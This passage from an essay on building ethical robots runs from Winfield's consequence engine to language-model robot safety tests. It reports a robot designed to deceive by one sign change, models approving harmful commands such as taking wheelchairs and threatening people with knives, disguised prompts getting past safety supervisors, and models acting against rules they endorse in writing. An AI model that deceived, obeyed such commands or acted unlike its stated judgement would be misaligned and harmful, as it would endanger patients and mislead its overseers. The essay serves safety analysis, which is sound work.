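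The danger of surveillance also complicates the demand for an honest robot. The delivery robot's cameras and microphones may record two nurses complaining about their manager as well as the package breaking. The pharmacist is entitled to hear about the package. But if the robot also reported the complaint to the manager, the nurses would be right to stop talking near it, even if everything it reported were true.

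## Robots built to behave ethically, and how they did

If someone could build a delivery robot that behaved well without caring about anyone, it would meet most of its co-workers' needs. Several research groups tried this before language models could control robots. Their robots were simple enough that an outsider can follow each decision and see where it went wrong. Robots run by language models can do far more, but nobody can trace their decisions in the same way, so developers have to learn how they behave mainly by testing them.

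### A robot that blocks the way to a hole

In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) recalls that until 2014 he thought it impossible to build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind after imagining someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander will usually step in, partly out of kindness and partly because they can predict what will happen next. Roboticists could already make such predictions with the simulators they use to test a robot's program before running it on a real machine. Winfield proposed running a simulator as part of the robot.

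Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe the result, which they call a consequence engine. Every half second it goes through these steps:

1. It takes the current position and direction of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. It simulates the next ten seconds for each action the robot could take.
3. It scores how dangerous each outcome is for the robot and for the other party, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
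4. It applies a rule to the scores and passes the result to the robot's ordinary controls.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was enough for 300 simulated seconds, or 30 possible actions. Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simpler case, in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
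|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the rule, the robot keeps itself safe if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. Otherwise it must take the action least dangerous for the person. Here only "ahead right" affects the person's safety, so the robot accepts a collision it would normally avoid. The rule resembles Asimov's first law, including the part about not allowing harm through inaction.

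The experiment used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, one of which stood in for the person. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The stand-in couldn't detect it and drove straight towards it. When the ethical robot was alone, it always steered round the hole to its destination. When there was one stand-in to save, it left its route and moved into the stand-in's path. The stand-in's collision avoidance then turned it aside, and the ethical robot continued to its destination. This worked in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

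Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, as far from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it usually had time to reach at least one.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the same experiment, Winfield (2014) describes videos of the robot setting off towards one stand-in, noticing the other and changing direction, until it was too late to save either. The consequence engine started afresh every half second, with no reason to favour either stand-in and no rule giving weight to a rescue already begun. When the robot did save one, it was often by luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, and the danger to one stand-in sometimes showed up first.

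Winfield left out any rule for choosing between the two stand-ins, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. A reader of the blog quoted Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots facing two equal harms choose at random and then stick to their choice. Doing the same would probably have saved at least one stand-in in most of the 14 failed runs. The robot hardly needed an ethicist, because its values were good enough for the task. It also needed to stick to a decision, which lists of moral principles seldom mention.

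The researchers had also done the hardest part of the work for the robot. An overhead camera system supplied everyone's position, and the simulator ran on a laptop. The researchers had given the robot the hole's location, so it could not have responded to a hole that opened during the experiment. In a hospital, somebody would have to specify that wet floors and loose drip lines are hazards too.

Opinions differ on whether such a machine should be called ethical. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, quoted by Robohub, thought it was ethical in a limited sense, because it takes into account one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions. Winfield calls it an "ethical zombie", since it can't choose to behave differently or justify what it did. Sharkey suggests it may be closer to a cash machine, because it deals with only one kind of situation. In 2025, Winfield wrote that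 there were still no ethical robots in the real world and probably wouldn't be any for some years.

### The shell game

Winfield's next experiments made him more doubtful about the project. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe a game in which you bet against a swindler who has hidden a ball under one of several cups. Your robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and stops you whenever you reach for the wrong cup.

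They staged a version of this with two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall and two marked spots on the floor in place of the cups. One robot played the person and walked towards a spot without knowing whether it was the right one. The assistant knew. About once a second, it considered five actions, which were to do nothing, walk to the left or right spot, or point to the left or right spot. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up, and gave each of them a score:

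q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between a robot's predicted final position and the wrong spot. A robot that ends up on the wrong spot scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away from it scores more than 0.99. One further line of code turns the person's score, q(person), and the assistant's own, q(robot), into the value of the action. By changing only that line, Vanderelst and Winfield produced three different assistants:

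| Assistant | Value of an action | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q(person) | Pointed out the right spot if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q(robot) | Went to the right spot itself, even if it blocked the person |
| Deceptive | −q(person) | Pointed to the wrong spot if the person was heading for the right one |

The deceptive assistant, which Vanderelst and Winfield call aggressive, differs from the helpful one by a minus sign. It gained nothing from deceiving the stand-in. The deception worked because the researchers had programmed the stand-in to believe whatever the assistant pointed to. The experiment therefore demonstrates a weakness in the design but doesn't measure how easily a robot could fool people.

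In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still recommended ethical robots, provided that laws kept people from misusing them. But in the published version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), they seriously doubt that it is wise to put ethical decision making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle bad behaviour, much as Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests, and a user or technician could choose the wrong settings. Vanderelst and Winfield worry most that a hacker could alter the rules of a whole fleet. They argue that explicitly ethical robots are especially vulnerable because so much of their behaviour depends on a few rules.

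One possible defence is to make the robot confirm its rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a robot that failed this check would shut down, while in the 2018 version it would carry on without its ethics. A hospital would have to choose between the two. If the delivery robot shut down, the antibiotic might not arrive. If it carried on, it would still brake for people but might roll past a patient in trouble.

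The experiment is a better argument for protecting a robot's rules than for leaving them out. The hospital robot has to predict where people will walk so that it doesn't hit them, but any robot that can do this could also use its predictions to get in their way. An ethical robot also has to know what people want and what could hurt them, which makes it more dangerous if someone misuses it. That is a reason to give a delivery robot only as much of this knowledge as its work requires.

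### A governor for weapons and a robot with pills

Arkin's ethical governor, from 2009, was a component that checked an armed robot's proposed actions before the robot carried them out. As Sharkey describes it, the governor blocked any action that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement, or that the robot's instructions didn't call for. It then compared the expected damage to civilians with a table of how much was acceptable for a target of that military importance. In simulated missions, it kept the damage within those limits.

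A critic, Matthias, objected that many of the rules were too vague to apply. One rule, written for Kosovo, allowed soldiers to fire at a person who "is about to commit an act which endangers life", and a robot would have to understand people's intentions to follow it. Matthias also pointed out that the military could override the governor, which made its decisions more like advice.

The Andersons started from cases instead of rules. Their program MedEthEx dealt with patients who refuse a recommended treatment. A refusal can set a carer's duty to respect the patient's choice against the duties to help the patient and prevent harm. The Andersons gave the program examples in which people had already settled on the right answer, and it searched for a principle that fitted them. The principle it found, which no one had written into the program, was that a carer should challenge the refusal if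 the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great benefit.

A related system, EthEl, ran on a small humanoid robot. It decided when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal to an overseer. The Andersons admitted it was limited but thought they could extend it.

Both designs were easy to inspect, since a hospital could read the governor's constraints or the Andersons' principle and object to them. But neither system could distinguish a confused patient from a merely stubborn one, and problems like this led Sharkey to prefer keeping robots out of such work.

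### Constitutions for robots

In 2009, roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English. By 2025, it had become practical to instruct robots in English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's models "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that a model reads before it responds to an instruction.

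The rules were meant to cover common-sense hazards too numerous for engineers to list in full, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. To find them, Sermanet and colleagues started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. One AI model suggested how to make a scene more dangerous, for example by adding a small child next to the robot, and another altered the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Other scenes came from hospital reports of injuries.

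The same material became a test called ASIMOV, which measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. In one scene, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child and go on crushing rubbish. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one. Sermanet and colleagues also had a model look for exceptions and amend the rules, which raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

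Even the best constitution led to the wrong answer, by human standards, on about one question in six. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since people also differ about what is desirable. But a robot that misjudged one in six instructions on a ward would still need a lot of supervision.

They also found that a very short constitution relies on the model being well-intentioned, while a long and detailed one holds up better if somebody has tampered with the model. This partly addresses the problem shown by the shell game. An attacker could change a constitution as easily as a line of code, but a ward manager can read it and might notice that a rule about patients is missing.

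A second version of the test looked more closely at physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used injury reports from about 100 American hospitals to write 319 scenarios and generate 287 short videos. They also made 164 pictures in which a model had to choose objects that a robot could handle within its stated limits, such as a maximum weight. They tested the leading models of September 2025:

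| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct (average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Tell whether the danger is severe | 88.7% correct (same three models) |
| Judge whether an action would make things better or worse | 74% correct for top models |
| Judge how bad the danger would be after the action | 66% correct for top models |
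| Find the last moment to step in, to within half a second of people's answer | 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Keep to the robot's physical limits | Models broke them in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

Winfield's e-puck was programmed to respond to danger but had to be told where the danger was. By contrast, these models were much better at recognising danger in a description than at deciding what to do about it. They also did worse with videos than with text, which matters because a robot in a corridor has only its cameras and sensors to rely on.

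Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last safe moment were off by about three quarters of a second on average. Someone walking at a normal pace covers roughly a metre in that time, which is the whole distance between the hospital robot and the visitor with the phone. Newer models are better, but large ones often run on remote computers. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs this way, which delays its responses. Simple sensors on the robot itself should therefore handle emergency braking.

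Google DeepMind doesn't rely on a language model alone either. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Some safeguards concern what the robot understands, and others concern its hardware and how people operate it.

In July 2026 the company released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and directs a second model, which moves the body. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. Parada (2026) announced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises tasks that can't be done, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The hospital robot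 needs to ask for help in this way when a nurse and a stores manager want different things.

DeepMind's system is much like Arkin's governor, because one part can veto what another part is about to do. But Arkin's governor checked a list of constraints that anyone could read, while DeepMind's system uses a language model to do the checking, and nobody can say in advance everything it will let through.

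Its newest supervisor, Gemini 4 Argon, lets through far fewer disguised orders than the July model, which blocked only 73.5% of them according to UA.News and 82% according to Infobae. By UA.News's figures, about 400 of the 1,500 test prompts would have got past the old model and 18 past the new one. But an attacker needs only one prompt to work. If each new prompt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, someone who tried 58 would have about an even chance of getting the robot to do something dangerous. A hospital should therefore also limit how often a stranger can try.

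### Robots that do as they are told

Many robots have no such supervisor. In 2025, researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University tested language models as controllers for robots that help people in everyday settings, such as a kitchen or an older person's home. CNews' *Роботы с ИИ провалили тесты на безопасность* (2025) reports that every model approved at least one command that could seriously harm someone. Models approved commands to take away a person's wheelchair, threaten office staff with a knife, secretly record people in private places and steal credit card details.

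The models also had access to personal information about the people they were helping, including their religion. One model made the robot's face show disgust at people of a particular faith. A collision sensor would not detect this, but a patient would have good reason to complain about it. Rumaisa Azeem, one of the researchers, wants AI that controls robots around vulnerable people to meet standards as strict as those for new medicines and medical devices.

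Approving a command is easier than carrying it out. Robocurve's robot-arm test, called RoboHarm, recorded both. Three models each received five dangerous instructions, 20 times each. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives these totals:

| Model | Refused for safety | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
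| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Astra's two refusals came when it was asked to put a can of compressed air on a burner and a power bank in water, though Leong's account said it refused nothing. Fable refused only to stab the doll, telling the testers, "I'm not willing to have a real robot perform a stabbing motion." Yet according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*, Fable put the can on the burner in 16 of its 20 trials, even though an exploding can could injure a person and stabbing a doll injures nobody.

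Fable may have reacted to the violent word or to the doll's human shape. Tom's Hardware points out that the test can't separate the two, because only the doll task has either. Each instruction also had just one wording. MolmoAct2 is a different kind of model that can't refuse in words, so its zero isn't evidence about its values. Still, the results suggest that a model may object to an order that sounds cruel but carry out a more dangerous one that sounds like a chore. Most bad orders in a hospital, such as "Fetch the linen first", wouldn't sound cruel.

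### The same four situations

None of these systems was built to deliver medicines, but each could handle some of the hospital robot's week:

| Design | Visitor with a phone | Antibiotic or linen | Crushed package | Stumbling patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield's consequence engine | Yes, if it can track him | No | No | Only if somebody has defined a fall as a danger |
| Arkin's governor | Can forbid driving on | Can forbid delaying a medicine, if a rule says so | Can block an answer that contradicts the records | Can forbid driving on, but doesn't call anyone |
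| The Andersons' system | No | Yes, after training on suitable cases | No | Can decide to report, once it knows he is in trouble |
| Language model with a supervisor | Yes, with separate brakes | Often, and it can ask | Can explain what happened, though perhaps falsely | Has the best chance of noticing him |

The governor's entry for the patient shows the limits of a veto. If helping him is the only acceptable course and the rest of the system never proposes it, the governor can only leave the robot standing beside him. A nurse might find them sooner than if the robot had driven away, but the patient needs her immediately.

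The Andersons' method suits the conflicting orders best. Pharmacists and nurses could give the system a few dozen past conflicts with the answers they agreed on, and it could then state the principle it had learned. It would still have to find out that the linen was for an operation. A robot using a language model could ask the stores manager why the linen was urgent and understand his reply, but a manager who exaggerated could also sway it.

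A language model can put the robot's records of the crushed package into words, but the pharmacist should still be able to read them directly.

Language models help most in cases like the stumbling patient, because they can recognise many kinds of trouble that nobody has defined for them. The tests in this section mostly measured how well they refuse bad orders or judge scenes. In the corridor, the robot has a legitimate order and must interrupt it without being asked, so a robot that scores well on refusing harm could still drive past the patient.

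### Can a robot pass a test of morality?

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality. Allen and his colleagues saw that this would reward machines for talking well, so they considered letting the judge compare descriptions of what each had done. A machine might then fail by behaving noticeably better than people do. They suggested asking instead which of the two had behaved less morally, but a machine could pass that version while doing plainly wrong things that people also do.

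In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that a test based on imitation can reward deception and poor reasoning, and that it sets too low a standard for a machine that could do better than a person. They wanted designers to verify how a system reaches its decisions instead.

Language models have since made their objection more pressing. In a modified moral Turing test that Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published in 2024, American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral judgements above those of humans on almost every measure. They could still pick out the machine's answers more often than chance, possibly because the answers were so good. This result is of almost no use to a hospital, because a robot that writes well about honesty may still not admit that it broke the vials.

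Formal verification comes closer to what Arnold and Scheutz wanted. Engineers describe a system mathematically and prove that it can never break a certain rule, often by having a computer check every possible case. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield applied this method to the consequence engine.

A consequence engine lends itself to exhaustive checking. Suppose the robot has four actions, and each can leave the person with a danger score of 0, 4 or 10. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations of scores. A computer can go through all of them and confirm that the robot never picks an action that is worse for the person than another it could have taken. With two people in danger there are 6,561 combinations, which a computer can still check easily.

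That proof would not have revealed the dithering. Each of the robot's decisions could follow the rule while the series of decisions saved nobody. Catching the fault would have required checking whether the robot always finishes a rescue it has begun, and Winfield's team learned to check that only by watching the robot fail. The proof also assumes that the scores are right. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe a robot that relies on internal simulations instead of verifying logical statements. If its simulation wrongly predicts that a patient will stay on his feet, the robot can follow a flawless rule and still fail to help him.

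Engineers can't check every case for a large language model, because it can receive endlessly many inputs and nobody wrote its rules. But they can verify the simple parts around it. They could prove, for example, that the drawers open only for a staff badge, and that no command from the model can make the robot exceed walking pace when its sensors detect a person within two metres. These proofs would cover much of what could go physically wrong, but not what the robot tells the pharmacist.

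### What models say and what they do

When nobody can verify a model's conduct, asking it what it would do is a risky substitute, as several findings from 2026 show. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models in a simulated financial system when they can only write and when they can also carry out transactions, under the same instructions and rules. Some models that followed the rules in writing broke them once they could act.

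The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar result outside robotics in October 2026. It found that a model that had carried out a cyberattack often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) states the general conclusion in its title.

One possible reason is that asking a model "Is this harmful?" directs its attention to the harm, while giving it a task directs its attention to getting the job done. A robot delivering an antibiotic along a corridor has to consider, without being prompted, whether it would be wrong to leave the man at the handrail.

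This affects how much we can conclude from the ASIMOV results. In the first version, models judged instructions, and in most of the second they judged scenes. RoboHarm recorded what models did, but not whether they thought the can on the burner was dangerous. Fable may have recognized the danger and gone ahead, or it may not have recognized it. A manufacturer would need to know which, because the first fault requires changing the model's priorities and the second requires improving its knowledge of compressed air. The financial experiment suggests testing this by putting the same model in the same situation twice, once to act and once only to judge.

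A hospital could also test its robot's conduct directly, by having actors stumble in front of it while it was on an errand. To be 95% confident that the robot misses fewer than one fall in a hundred, the hospital would have to stage 299 falls and see it stop for every one. The falls would have to resemble those of real patients, including patients holding drip stands, and the hospital would have to repeat the whole test after a major software update.
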